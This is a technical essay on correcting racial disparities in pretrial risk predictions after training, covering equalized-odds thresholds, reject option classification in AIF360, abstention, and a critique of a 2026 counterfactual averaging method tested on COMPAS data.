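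On the tutorial's training data, the uncorrected model is right for 67.8% of people and the threshold version for 64.8%. Randomly changing the model's labels instead would give about 62.7%, based on the four-probability calculation applied to its error rates. Using the scores therefore reduces the accuracy loss from about 5.1 percentage points to 3.0.

On the tutorial's 792 validation people, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 62.2%, and the larger of the two gaps between the groups shrank from 23 points to 8. The tutorial also tried a simpler correction, which only raised the threshold for Black defendants to 0.59, the value that matched the groups' false positive rates on the training data. This correction involves no randomness, and on the validation data it gave 63.3% accuracy with a largest gap of 3 points. The two corrections differ in accuracy by only eight people, which is too few to justify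 preferring the simpler one, but the result is a good reason to try it. Equalizing only false positive rates is a case of what Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, which requires equal treatment only among people with the favourable outcome and generally needs no randomness when applied to scores.

In an older Fairlearn example, *Binary Classification on COMPAS dataset*, using scores gave no advantage over a label lottery on new people. Accuracy on the 1,742 test people fell by 5.2 points, from 66.1% to 60.9%, while a label lottery fitted to the same model's training data would have scored about 61.0%. The advantage of using scores is guaranteed only on the data used for fitting. Accuracy rose slightly for white defendants, so the overall drop came entirely from Black defendants. For Black defendants, the share of re-arrests caught fell from 66% to 34%, and the false positive rate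 fell from 34% to 15%.

Interpreting a result from Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer requires knowing the version and settings. According to Fairlearn's reference page, the tool used the model's `predict` output by default until version 0.10, which for an ordinary classifier means labels. Since then it has used scores whenever the model provides them. An older result with default settings may therefore come from randomly changing labels, which loses more accuracy than setting thresholds on scores, despite the tool's name. The user can choose accuracy or balanced accuracy as the objective. The tool can allow a small gap between groups under other constraints, but not under equalized odds.

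### When correcting afterwards goes badly wrong

Both versions leave the model unchanged and adjust its output. Hardt and colleagues justify this by proving that if the score is the true probability of re-arrest given all the information available to the model, including race, then correcting it gives the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds. Under that condition, methods that build fairness into training cannot satisfy equalized odds with higher accuracy.

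Real scores only approximate that probability, so the paper also bounds the extra loss that results. This loss is at most 2√2 times the distance between the real score and the ideal one. The distance is the largest difference, within any group and outcome, in the share of people above any threshold. The guarantee is weak for the COMPAS data, because a distance of 5 points would allow an extra loss of 14 points of accuracy, more than COMPAS's entire margin over the constant guess.

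*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where the correction fails completely. Suppose that half of all people have the outcome, that group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and that one other input matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no model copies group membership and is right for 95% of people. Its labels contain no information except the group, so forcing the error rates to match removes everything useful for prediction, and accuracy drops to 50%. A model that copied the other input would have had equal error rates without correction and been right 90% of the time.

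A good score would avoid this failure. In the same example, the true probability is 0.99 or 0.68 in one group and 0.32 or 0.01 in the other, depending on the second input. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second recover the 90% rule exactly. This is a second reason to correct scores instead of labels, besides the smaller loss of accuracy in ordinary cases.

Using scores does not help in the paper's other example, where the model is limited to very few inputs or to small weights. The model uses up that limit on group membership, so its score also ignores the second input. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, training has to take fairness into account. They propose first training under an approximate fairness constraint, then correcting the remaining unfairness on fresh data. They also prove that the general training problem is computationally intractable,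 and offer a weaker constraint that makes it manageable for some models.

The COMPAS data seem quite different from these examples. Those failures depend on race being the best predictor of the outcome, whereas adding race to Farič and Bratko's six-input model left its accuracy almost unchanged. A milder form of the problem could still arise if a model relied more on an input closely related to race than on one that was nearly as useful but less closely related.

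Woodworth and colleagues also point out that no finite sample can confirm exactly equal error rates. They give a formula for a sample size large enough to distinguish a perfectly equal rule from one with a gap of a given size. For a gap of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and groups in the proportions of ProPublica's file, the formula gives about 66,000 people. This bound is cautious, and a practical test would need far fewer people, but a thousand test cases are still weak evidence of exact equality.

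*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the main empirical reply. Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the original method. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, using ordinary methods and five methods that build fairness into the data or the training. They took the most accurate model on each dataset and set group thresholds on its scores. Whatever size of gap they permitted between groups, this approach matched or beat everything else they tried, within the margin of error.

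Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Competing methods often left some gap between the groups, while post-processing had to remove all of it. Competing methods also sometimes started from a better underlying model. To address the second problem, Cruz and Hardt chose the group thresholds that made each fairness-trained model as accurate as possible with no fairness constraint, a step they call unprocessing. This showed how good the model's scores were before any correction. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a method designed for fairness, so such training can be worthwhile simply because it sometimes yields better scores.

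The study is strong evidence that the failures Woodworth and colleagues described are rare in large tables of ordinary data, where good methods probably get close to the true probabilities. It is weaker evidence about COMPAS. Cruz and Hardt deliberately excluded the COMPAS data because of errors in its collection, and their smallest dataset had 49,000 rows, about nine times the number of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's filtered file. They also corrected scores rather than labels, so their result does not justify AIF360's random changes to labels. They advise starting with the best available model, which a county that has bought COMPAS may not be free to do.

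## Relabelling uncertain cases with the reject option

Reject option classification changes labels only for people whose scores lie near the threshold, and does so without randomization. Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang introduced it in *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification* (2012). *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, by Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), gives a fuller account of the theory.

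The user picks a threshold, θ (theta), between 0.5 and 1. For each defendant, the rule compares the probability of the more likely outcome with θ. If the probability is at most θ, the defendant falls in the *critical region*, where the label depends only on race. Black defendants there get "low risk" and white defendants get "high risk". For example, a defendant with a score of 0.43 has an estimated 57% chance of no new arrest, so they fall in the critical region if θ is at least 0.57. Defendants outside the region keep their ordinary label.

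The name "reject option" is misleading. *Post-processing Algorithms*, an online course text, explains that a reject option traditionally leaves uncertain cases to a different process, such as expert review. Kamiran's rule immediately replaces the model's label with another, so every defendant still gets an automatic label and no human reviews the uncertain cases. Some guides blur this difference. The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* page warns that the method may reject too many instances, which could easily lead a county to think somebody will review them.

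### Two thresholds and a ratio of losses

With θ = 0.6, the critical region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A Black defendant is labelled high-risk only with a score above 0.6, while a white defendant is labelled high-risk from 0.4 upwards. The method is therefore equivalent to using a threshold of θ for Black defendants and 1 − θ for white defendants. The following example applies it to four invented people.

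| Defendant | Score | Label at 0.5 | In the critical region? | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Black | 0.57 | High | Yes | Low |
| B, white | 0.43 | Low | Yes | High |
| C, white | 0.57 | High | Yes | High |
| D, Black | 0.66 | High | No | High |

A and C have the same score but get opposite labels. A also gets a better label than B, although A's estimated risk is 14 points higher.

Hardt and colleagues' score-based version of equalized odds also uses group thresholds, but it sets each one separately, and randomizes where necessary, until both error rates match across groups. The reject option has only one number to adjust, so it can usually close one gap between the groups, but it would close the FPR and TPR gaps together only by chance.

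The same rule follows from giving errors different weights. Suppose a false positive on a Black defendant counts 1.5 times as much as a missed re-arrest. At a score of 0.6, a high-risk label has a 40% chance of being a false positive, and a low-risk label has a 60% chance of being a missed re-arrest. Since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, the two expected losses are equal, and 0.6 is the right threshold. For white defendants, a missed re-arrest counts 1.5 times as much as a false positive, and the threshold is 0.4. In general, thresholds of θ and 1 − θ correspond to a weight ratio of θ/(1 − θ).

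At θ = 0.6, a false positive counts as much as 1.5 missed re-arrests if the defendant is Black and two-thirds of one if the defendant is white, so it counts 2.25 times as much for the Black defendant. At θ = 0.7, it counts 5.4 times as much. A county that sets θ is therefore making a value judgement about this ratio, even if it would hesitate to write the number into its policy.

### The theory that bias acts on close calls

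Kamiran and colleagues justify the rule with a model of how biased decisions arise. A decision maker first scores a person on merit, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount because of the person's group. An unfair deduction of five points, for example, changes the decision only for people within five points of the cutoff. Past decisions near the cutoff are therefore the most likely to be biased, and a classifier trained on them learns the bias.

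That account is plausible for a university admissions committee, the kind of case the paper uses as an illustration. It suits the COMPAS data much less well, because the outcome there is an arrest, not an official's decision based on comparing a score with a cutoff. Heavier policing of some neighbourhoods can add arrests among people whose estimated risk is 0.15 as well as among those at 0.5. It also adds prior arrests, which raise the score and can move someone well past the critical region, where the reject option does not change labels.

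Raising the threshold for Black defendants can only increase their share of low-risk labels, and lowering it for white defendants can only reduce theirs. The DPD therefore rises as θ grows, whatever caused the original gap, so a smaller gap after the correction is not evidence that the model was biased near the threshold.

The theory matters for judging whether the new labels are closer to the truth. If bias had corrupted the recorded outcomes near the threshold, some of the measured loss in accuracy would not be real, because some of the new labels would be counted as errors only because the records were wrong. Testing this would require outcomes free of the bias, which the COMPAS data lacks. Kamiran and colleagues say that a user with a non-discriminatory dataset could estimate the size of the bias. Without one, they suggest that an expert choose the value.

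They also offer a more careful variant based on a legal procedure called situation testing. For each person in the critical region, it finds the most similar people in the other group and assigns the label most of them have. A Black defendant would get a low-risk label only if similar white defendants mostly had no new arrest. This at least checks for different treatment before changing a label, although it would need a wider region to close the same gap. Another variant relabels people on whom several models disagree, which suits models that produce no probabilities.

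The basic rule does not stop relabelling people when the two groups reach equal rates of favourable labels. The course text applies the rule with θ = 0.7 to ten invented people, six citizens and four noncitizens. Before relabelling, 100% of citizens and 25% of noncitizens get the favourable label. Afterwards, 67% of citizens and 75% of noncitizens do, so the gap now favours noncitizens. The number of correct labels falls from nine to seven.

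### Why relabelling near 0.5 costs least

Suppose the scores are *calibrated*, which means that 57% of the people with a score of 0.57 have a new arrest. A high-risk label is right for 57 of every 100 such people and a low-risk label for 43, so switching from high to low loses 14 correct labels. At a score of s, replacing the likelier label with the other one loses |2s − 1| correct labels per person on average. This loss is zero at 0.5, 0.2 at either edge of the region when θ = 0.6, and 0.8 at a score of 0.9. For any given number of changed labels, accuracy therefore falls least when the people relabelled are those with scores closest to 0.5.

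If the relabelled people are spread evenly over the region, relabelling at θ = 0.6 loses about 10 correct labels for every 100 changed. The equalized odds lottery on COMPAS's labels, which ignores scores, lost about 34 per 100. The difference shows how much information the lottery discards, but it does not make the reject option better, because the two corrections pursue different goals.

Kamiran and colleagues say that the expected loss is the minimum possible for any given θ. This holds for a fixed number of changed labels, but a county is more likely to want a fixed reduction in the demographic parity difference (DPD), and a region symmetric around 0.5 generally doesn't achieve that with the least loss of accuracy. ProPublica's file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, so relabelling one white defendant changes the DPD about 1.5 times as much as relabelling one Black defendant.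 To reach a given DPD with the least loss of accuracy, the white threshold should move about 1.5 times as far from 0.5 as the Black one.

The 998 people whom ProPublica kept past the cutoff make calibration a problem in these data, because they inflate the odds of re-arrest by a factor of about 1.44. If they otherwise resemble the rest of those re-arrested, a model trained on the published file gives scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to people whose real chances are about 32%, 41% and 51%. Moving Black defendants in the upper half of the region to low risk would then mostly correct errors, while moving white defendants in the lower half to high risk would lose between 18 and 37 correct labels per 100 people moved. A county in that position would do better to raise the threshold for Black defendants and keep the threshold for white defendants unchanged. A test on the published file would not reveal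 this, because the test data contain the same error.

COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so a county that wanted to apply the rule to them would first have to calculate from its own records the share of people at each score who were arrested again. The county could then widen the region of uncertain cases only by a whole score at a time.

### The search in AIF360

AIF360 offers two versions of the reject option. In its scikit-learn interface, the user sets the threshold and the margin, which is half the width of the region. The defaults, 0.5 and 0.1, give the same region as θ = 0.6.

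The older version searches for both settings. The code in AIF360 version 0.2.3 goes through the following steps:

1. It takes 100 thresholds, evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99.
2. For each threshold it tries 50 margins, from zero up to the widest that fits between 0 and 1. That makes 5,000 combinations.
3. It relabels everyone in the fitting data under each combination, then computes balanced accuracy and one fairness metric.
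4. Among the combinations that keep the metric between −0.05 and 0.05, it picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

The default metric is the DPD, which AIF360 calls the statistical parity difference. The user can instead choose the AOD or the gap in the share of people without a new arrest who get a low-risk label.

Because the threshold can move, the search may relabel people who are not especially uncertain. AIF360's notebook *demo reject option classification* gives an example on the COMPAS data, using 70% of the data for training, 15% for fitting the correction and 15% for testing. Its thresholds apply to the probability of the favourable outcome, so they are subtracted from 1 here to give re-arrest scores. Without a fairness constraint, the best threshold is a re-arrest score of 0.485 for everyone. The search then picks a region from 0.348 to 0.484. Everyone in this region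 has a score below 0.5, so it excludes people at 0.5, whose predictions are the most uncertain.

The correction also affects the two groups very differently. The Black threshold is the top of the region, 0.484, almost unchanged, while the white threshold falls from 0.485 to 0.348. Almost all of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from giving more white defendants high-risk labels, and hardly any Black defendants get a better label. If the label led to detention, the county would detain more white defendants and release practically no additional Black ones. The DPD alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to convert the fitted settings into two thresholds and report them.

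Part of this shift comes from using balanced accuracy. With calibrated scores, plain accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5, while balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold equal to the re-arrest rate. That rate is lower in Barenstein's corrected file, so the search would tend to choose an even lower threshold there. If the loss is measured in plain accuracy, the uncorrected model's threshold should still be chosen by balanced accuracy. Otherwise, the result combines the effect of the fairness correction with the effect of moving the threshold.

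The limit of ±0.05 applies only to the fitting data. In the demo, the correction moved the DPD from −0.323 to −0.047 on the fitting part and from −0.249 to +0.058 on the test part, where it ended outside the limit and with the opposite sign. The correction raised the DPD by similar amounts, 28 and 31 points, but the starting gaps differed. That difference is unsurprising, because with about 800 people in each part, chance alone gives the DPD a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 points. Balanced accuracy rose slightly on the fitting part and fell on the test part.

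The search also controls only the metric the user chose. In the test part, the DPD was +0.058 but the AOD was +0.115, so the errors now favoured Black defendants by about 11 points on average. The two metrics must differ somewhat when re-arrest rates differ between groups, but at COMPAS's overall error rates the gap between them would be only about 4 points.

Choosing the AOD does not guarantee equalized odds either, because its two signed gaps can cancel each other out. In April 2024, someone objected in AIF360's *Issues* list that the library presents the metric as a relaxed form of equalized odds.

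### When no setting qualifies

If none of the 5,000 combinations keeps the metric within its limits, the code prints a warning and chooses the combination with the lowest signed value. Given DPDs of −0.24, −0.08 and +0.06, it would choose −0.24, which is the largest disparity and the one that most disadvantages Black defendants.

Widening the region can only raise the metric, so the lowest value always occurs at a margin of zero. The fallback therefore always switches the reject option off and uses a single threshold for all defendants, set where the gap against Black defendants is widest. A script that hides warnings would report this as the corrected model.

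With the default settings, the fallback should rarely occur on the COMPAS data. A threshold near 0.01 or 0.99 gives nearly everyone the same label, so the gap is close to zero and the threshold qualifies, even though the labels are useless. The fallback is most likely with a narrower range of thresholds or a model that gives many scores of exactly 0 or 1, such as a fully grown decision tree.

piwheels' *aif360* page dates version 0.2.3 to March 2020 and the current release, 0.6.1, to April 2024. The AIF360 documentation still gives the same search defaults, and the changes that AIF360 (2024) lists for version 0.6.0 include none to this method. The fallback may well be unchanged, but a user can settle the question by reading the last few lines of the `fit` function in the installed copy. A safer rule exists in Holistic AI's *reject_option_classification* module, which runs the same search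 and falls back on the value closest to zero.

Using the wrong outcome coding can reverse the correction. Holistic AI's module treats an outcome of 1 as favourable, and AIF360's scikit-learn interface does so by default, but ProPublica's file uses 1 for a new arrest. If a user passes that column in unchanged but sets the groups correctly, Black defendants in the critical region get the high-risk label. Comparing each group's low-risk share before and after the correction reveals the error.

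### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A model that truly abstains has three possible outputs: high risk, low risk and no prediction. *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method that lets the user fix the share of each group that must get a prediction, for example 90% of Black defendants and 95% of white ones. The method minimizes errors among the people it classifies, while giving each group the same share of favourable labels. The best rule makes no prediction for people whose scores fall within a band, and applies a threshold to everyone else. The threshold and the band's position and width differ by group.

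Fitting this rule requires scores and group membership but no outcomes, so a county could use data on recent defendants without waiting two years to see who is re-arrested. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that, with enough data, the abstention rates and the parity between groups come close to their targets, however poor the underlying model is. But with about 1,000 people in the fitting data, their bound on the remaining gap allows almost any value.

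They tested the method on US census records and on 1,000 German credit applicants, with sex as the protected attribute. On the credit data, abstaining on 1% of people was enough to make the shares of favourable labels for men and women much more equal while keeping the original accuracy. On the census data, accuracy with moderate abstention matched or exceeded the original. They present this as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although it leaves some people unclassified.

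The drawback of abstaining can be large, because the accuracy figure covers only the people who got a prediction. A model might be right 65% of the time overall but only 55% of the time on the least certain 30% of defendants. If it abstains on those 30%, its accuracy on the rest is 69%. If judges are then right on 55% of the cases it left out, overall accuracy is still 65%. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that whoever handles these cases does so accurately and fairly, and warn practitioners not to overlook the assumption.

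Abstention can also make disparities worse if a county designs it carelessly. Schreuder and Chzhen cite earlier work in which withholding predictions below the same confidence level for every group produced large differences in error rates between groups. Setting an abstention rate for each group gives the county more control over these differences, but it means deciding how many Black and how many white defendants will depend on a judge's discretion. To measure the effect on its decisions, a county would have to record what the judges decided in those cases and count their errors along with the model's.

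## Averaging predictions over both values of race

Counterfactual averaging changes scores instead of labels, and it uses the same rule for everyone. Arévalo and Oliva published it in April 2026 as Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions (CAFP). The county runs the model on each defendant twice, with race set to white and then to Black and every other input left as recorded, and compares the mean of the two scores with the usual threshold. The method has no settings to fit, so an experiment needs only training and test data. The example below applies it to four invented defendants, with a threshold of 0.5.

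| Defendant | Score with race set to Black | Score with race set to white | Mean | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Black | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | High | Low |
| B, white | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | Low | Low |
| C, Black | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | High | High |
| D, white | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 | Low | High |

A and B are alike in everything but race. The original model gave them different labels, and averaging gives them the same one.

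The two race values must be the ones used to train the model. If preprocessing rescaled the race column, as many standard pipelines do, 0 and 1 no longer stand for white and Black, and the averages will be wrong without any error message.

### Why few labels change

The *race effect* is the difference between a person's two scores. Averaging the two scores moves the original score by half the race effect, so a label can change only if the original score is within that distance of the threshold. In the table the race effect is 6 points, so only Black defendants with scores from 0.50 to 0.53 and white defendants with scores from 0.47 to 0.50 can get a new label.

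As with the reject option, changing labels this close to the threshold reduces accuracy the least. Suppose 1,000 defendants have scores that are calibrated within each race and spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. About 38 of them would get a new label, and the county would have about one fewer correct label, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. But the DPD would shrink by 7.5 points, because the share of low-risk labels would rise by 3.75 points among Black defendants and fall by 3.75 among white ones. Arévalo and Oliva report similar results for logistic regression on the COMPAS data.

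For a logistic regression without interactions (one in which race adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds), averaging gives the same labels as a reject option with θ = 0.53. A defendant's two scores average to 0.5 when the score is 0.53 with race set to Black and 0.47 with race set to white. A Black defendant therefore gets a high-risk label if their original score is above 0.53, and a white defendant if theirs is above 0.47.

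The user chooses θ in the reject option and can widen the region until the gap closes. In averaging, the size of the model's race effect determines the width, and any disparity that comes from the other inputs remains. The race effect also determines whether scores rise or fall. If a model gave Black defendants lower scores than white defendants with the same record, averaging would raise the scores of Black defendants.

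### Checking the theory

Arévalo and Oliva correctly prove that averaging moves each score by half the race effect. This limits the change in scores, but limiting the loss of accuracy also requires assuming that the scores are calibrated within each race. Under that assumption, and with a threshold of 0.5, changing a person's label lowers its chance of being correct by, on average, no more than that person's race effect. The loss of accuracy is therefore at most the share of labels changed multiplied by the largest race effect among the people whose labels change.

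Arévalo and Oliva also prove that averaged scores are statistically independent of race, and so satisfy demographic parity, if the model's other inputs are unrelated to race. The proof is sound, but the condition is demanding. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) reports that the two inputs most correlated with race in the COMPAS data are age and the number of prior offences. Those are also the two most useful inputs for predicting re-arrest. Arévalo and Oliva call the condition mild, but acknowledge that all three of their datasets violate it. If it did hold, a model trained without race would also satisfy demographic parity, because all its inputs would be unrelated to race.

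When the condition fails, averaging does not always reduce the information that scores carry about race, and it can introduce new disparities, contrary to their claims. Suppose police in a county used to arrest Black residents more readily but no longer do, so that a Black defendant with three prior arrests now has the same risk as a white defendant with two. An accurate model gives both a score of 0.48 and a low-risk label. It would give 0.56 to a white defendant with three priors and 0.40 to a Black defendant with two. Averaging changes the score of the white defendant with two priors to 0.44 and that of the Black defendant with three to 0.52, so only the Black defendant now gets a high-risk label. The original model used race to correct for a distortion in the arrest records, and averaging partly removes that correction.

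The published COMPAS results show smaller gaps after averaging, so this probably did not happen there. Anyone applying the method to other records should check the sign of the race effect first.

### The bound on equalized odds

According to Theorem 4, the paper's most ambitious result, the gap in error rates that remains after averaging is at most half the average race effect among people with the same outcome. The bound uses whichever outcome gives the larger average.

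The theorem that averaging equalizes error rates cannot be right. If a model does not use race, its race effect is zero and averaging leaves its predictions unchanged, so the theorem would imply that its error rates are already equal. COMPAS does not use race as an input, yet by ProPublica's counts its false positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by 21 percentage points.

The proof uses mean scores rather than labels, but the difference doesn't matter here because a label is a score of 0 or 1, and its mean among people with no new arrest is the false positive rate. The theorem would still fail if the predictions were better. Suppose that half of Black defendants and a quarter of white defendants have a 60% chance of re-arrest, everyone else has a 30% chance, and a race-blind model predicts each person's chance exactly. With a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 36%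 for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Write f(x, Black) and f(x, white) for the two scores of a person with other inputs x. Among people with the same outcome, the earlier steps correctly limit the gap in averaged scores to half the sum of two differences:

- the mean of f(x, white) among Black defendants minus its mean among white defendants, ignoring the sign
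- the mean of f(x, Black) among Black defendants minus its mean among white defendants, ignoring the sign

Each difference in the list compares different people while holding the race input fixed. The last line of the proof replaces these differences with the average size of f(x, Black) − f(x, white), which compares two scores for the same person. The two quantities are unrelated. If Black defendants have more prior arrests, the differences in the list can be large even when the race effect is zero.

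Averaging moves each score by half the race effect, so it can change the gap in mean scores among people with the same outcome by at most the mean of the two groups' average race effects. If the race effect is small, averaging will probably do little to narrow the gap.

The error matters because Arévalo and Oliva turn the bound into an algorithm and offer the result as a "fairness certificate". They suggest that a practitioner could use it to certify that a model meets a regulator's limit, or to choose between models. Any model that leaves out race, including COMPAS, would get a perfect certificate.

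Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about insurance prices in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. They describe an insurer whose customers' expected claims depend on one permitted characteristic. The protected characteristic adds no information about claims, but it is slightly correlated with the permitted one. A price equal to the expected claim ignores the protected characteristic and is as accurate as possible, yet it violates demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value. They find this puzzling and take it as a reason to doubt that insurers should have to meet those standards. One could equally conclude that ignoring a characteristic isn't enough to make a decision fair. The example shows that the absence of a race effect doesn't imply equalized odds.

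### An impossible result on the Adult data

Arévalo and Oliva also ran an ablation, which compares a method with versions of itself that lack some part. They used a logistic regression on the Adult data, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute was sex. They compared three sets of scores.

| Scores | Accuracy | DPD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
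| Sex as recorded | 84.64% | −0.1868 | −0.0961 |
| Sex flipped for everyone | 84.63% | −0.1775 | −0.0912 |
| Mean of the two | 84.32% | −0.1157 | +0.0075 |

They conclude that the averaging itself is crucial, because neither set of scores alone comes close to the improvement in the last row. But a logistic regression without interactions, using one threshold for everyone, cannot produce the results in that row.

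Suppose being male raises a person's score. Using the recorded sex, a woman needs stronger other qualifications than a man to get the high-income label. If sex is flipped, a man needs the stronger qualifications. Averaging the two scores makes the required qualifications the same for men and women, at a level between those two.

Going from recorded to averaged to flipped scores, the share of women with the high-income label can therefore only rise, and the share of men can only fall. The DPD, which is the women's share minus the men's, can then only rise, so its value under averaging must lie between −0.1868 and −0.1775. (If being male lowered the score, the shares would move in the opposite directions, but the limits would be the same.) The reported value is 6 points outside this range.

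The argument also holds separately for people who earn more than $50,000 and people who earn less. The AOD must therefore lie between −0.0961 and −0.0912, but the reported value is 10 points outside that range. Averaging over many runs doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the limits apply within each run. The effect of sex is also unlikely to change sign between runs in a dataset this large.

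Interactions between sex and other inputs could in principle produce these figures, but only if flipping sex changed many labels in both directions, the changes almost cancelled in the totals, and averaging kept mainly those that reduce the gap. A different threshold for the averaged scores, a different model or a programming error would be a simpler explanation, but the paper describes none of these. The ablation should not count as evidence for the method until someone reproduces it. Neither should the reduction in DPD of "up to 38%" in the abstract, which matches the result for this logistic regression.

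Arévalo and Oliva report seeing similar patterns in other datasets and models, but give no figures for flipped scores in those cases. Their COMPAS results are at least possible, since a race effect of about 6 points would produce a change of the reported size. A team repeating the experiment can check its code by also computing the flipped scores and confirming that, for a plain logistic regression, the gap for the averaged scores lies between the gaps for the original and flipped scores.

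### Earlier versions of the same idea

The paper presents counterfactual averaging as, to its authors' knowledge, the first post-processing technique to implement counterfactual fairness by averaging a model's outputs in this way, though the averaging itself is considerably older.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to stop permitted inputs from acting as proxies for prohibited ones, and tried it on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, estimate the expected claim using all characteristics, including the protected one, and then average the estimates over the values of the protected one with fixed weights. They describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as "essentially the same" as their own. With two groups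 and weights of one half, their method gives Arévalo and Oliva's formula.

Grabowicz and colleagues use the same average for classification, weighting each group by its share of the data, and call it the *marginal interventional mixture*. They describe it as post-processing, released a Python library for it, and tested it with logistic regression on COMPAS data over 30 random splits. This leaves little of the 2026 paper's claim to be first, apart from the equal weights and the link to counterfactual fairness. Its more useful contribution is testing averaging alongside the equalized odds correction and the reject option on the same models.

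The earlier work also handles some things better, beginning with the choice of weights, where group shares are a better default than equal weights. About 60% of the Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data are Black. If the race effect is 6 points for everyone, equal weights lower every Black defendant's score by 3 points and raise every white defendant's by 3, so the average estimated risk falls by 0.6 points. Weights of 60% and 40% would leave it unchanged. The difference is small here, but in a county where 90% of defendants were white, equal weights would raise the average by 2.4 points and so produce more high-risk labels overall.

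The insurance formula also works for any number of groups. A model with several race categories can produce one score for each, and the county can take the weighted mean of those scores. Arévalo and Oliva restrict their method to two groups and leave the extension to future work.

Lindholm and colleagues also describe a case where averaging fails. If an insurer records education and one of the categories is a girls' college, the data contain no men from that college, so the model has no basis for scoring a man in that category. This problem should rarely arise in a re-arrest model with few inputs. If the model used home address, the problem could arise in any neighbourhood where nearly all defendants are of one race, and a set of decision trees would still return a score even with little data to support it.

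### The missing race-blind model

Arévalo and Oliva do not compare averaging with the obvious alternative of training the model without race. Both approaches give a score that depends only on the other inputs. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from averaging and how much a county could get by leaving race out of the training data.

The two are not equivalent, because a model trained without race can use other inputs as stand-ins for it. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health insurer that has 589 customer-years of data, split by sex and smoking. The figures are claims per customer-year.

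| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.027 |
| Men | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Sex left out | 0.229 | 0.176 | 0.053 |
| Averaged over sex by group share | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.016 |

When the insurer leaves out sex, smoking appears to add 0.053 claims a year, about twice its effect among women and seven times its effect among men. Because 85% of the smokers are women and women claim more often, the estimate for smokers includes part of the effect of being a woman. Averaging removes that part by giving women the same weight among smokers as among non-smokers.

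Leaving race out of training can even give influence to an input that has no effect of its own. Grabowicz and colleagues imagine loan officers who set interest rates by salary and race and ignore where applicants live. A model trained on those decisions without race gives weight to the postcode, in proportion to its correlation with race. The result resembles redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there. If the model is instead trained with race and then averages over it, the postcode gets zero weight.

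The same thing could happen with prior offences in the COMPAS data. If being Black raises the estimated risk, other things equal, a model trained without race will tend to put extra weight on prior offences and youth, to the extent that these are more common among Black defendants. Averaging should then leave a smaller gap between the groups than training without race does.

Averaging predictions over both values of race may be less accurate than using a race-blind model. With enough data, a well-trained race-blind model has the lowest squared error of any predictor that uses only the other inputs, so averaging can at best match it. Averaging gives up the accuracy that comes from proxies for race, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it narrows the gap between racial groups.

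The available evidence doesn't settle how averaging compares with dropping race on the COMPAS data. Adding race barely changed the accuracy of Farič and Bratko's six-input model, but a race effect of a few points can change the DPD by several points without changing accuracy. Grabowicz and colleagues compared averaging with dropping the attribute, and on artificial data averaging left smaller disparities on every measure they used. For their COMPAS test, however, they removed 500 Black defendants without a new arrest to exaggerate the racial bias. Those results can't show how large the advantage would be on the unaltered records.

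A useful replication would train a race-blind model on each split and report its accuracy, DPD and AOD next to those of the averaged model. If the two models had similar gaps, a county would have no reason to collect race data just to average the predictions over race.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, report that all commonly used predictive algorithms leave out race, in line with a mainstream legal view that using it may be unconstitutional. They think this view is mistaken because almost every possible input is correlated with race, so leaving race out lets its proxies disadvantage Black defendants. Using data from New York City's pretrial system, they tested two statistical methods for removing both the direct and proxy effects of race. Both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. This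 result is the best reason to think that a race-blind model may not be good enough, although it comes from another city and other models.

COMPAS does not use race as an input, so a county that buys it cannot change its scores with counterfactual averaging. The score would be the same for both values of race. All the published results of averaging "on COMPAS" come from new models that researchers trained on ProPublica's records with race as an input.

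### How this differs from counterfactual fairness

The name suggests a close link with *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) defined in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. (Counterfactual equalized odds, despite its name, concerns what a defendant would do under a different decision.)

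If a defendant had been of another race, more than the entry in the race column would be different. A Black defendant with four prior arrests might have had only two if he had been white, because the police would have stopped him less often. Estimating that number requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what race affects and by how much. Counterfactual averaging changes the race entry but leaves the four arrests in place. Arévalo and Oliva say they use the word "counterfactual" in a "purely operational" sense, and they adopt a weaker definition of fairness, which a model meets if changing only the race input never changes the score. Any model that doesn't take race as an input meets this definition, even if it relies heavily on proxies for race.

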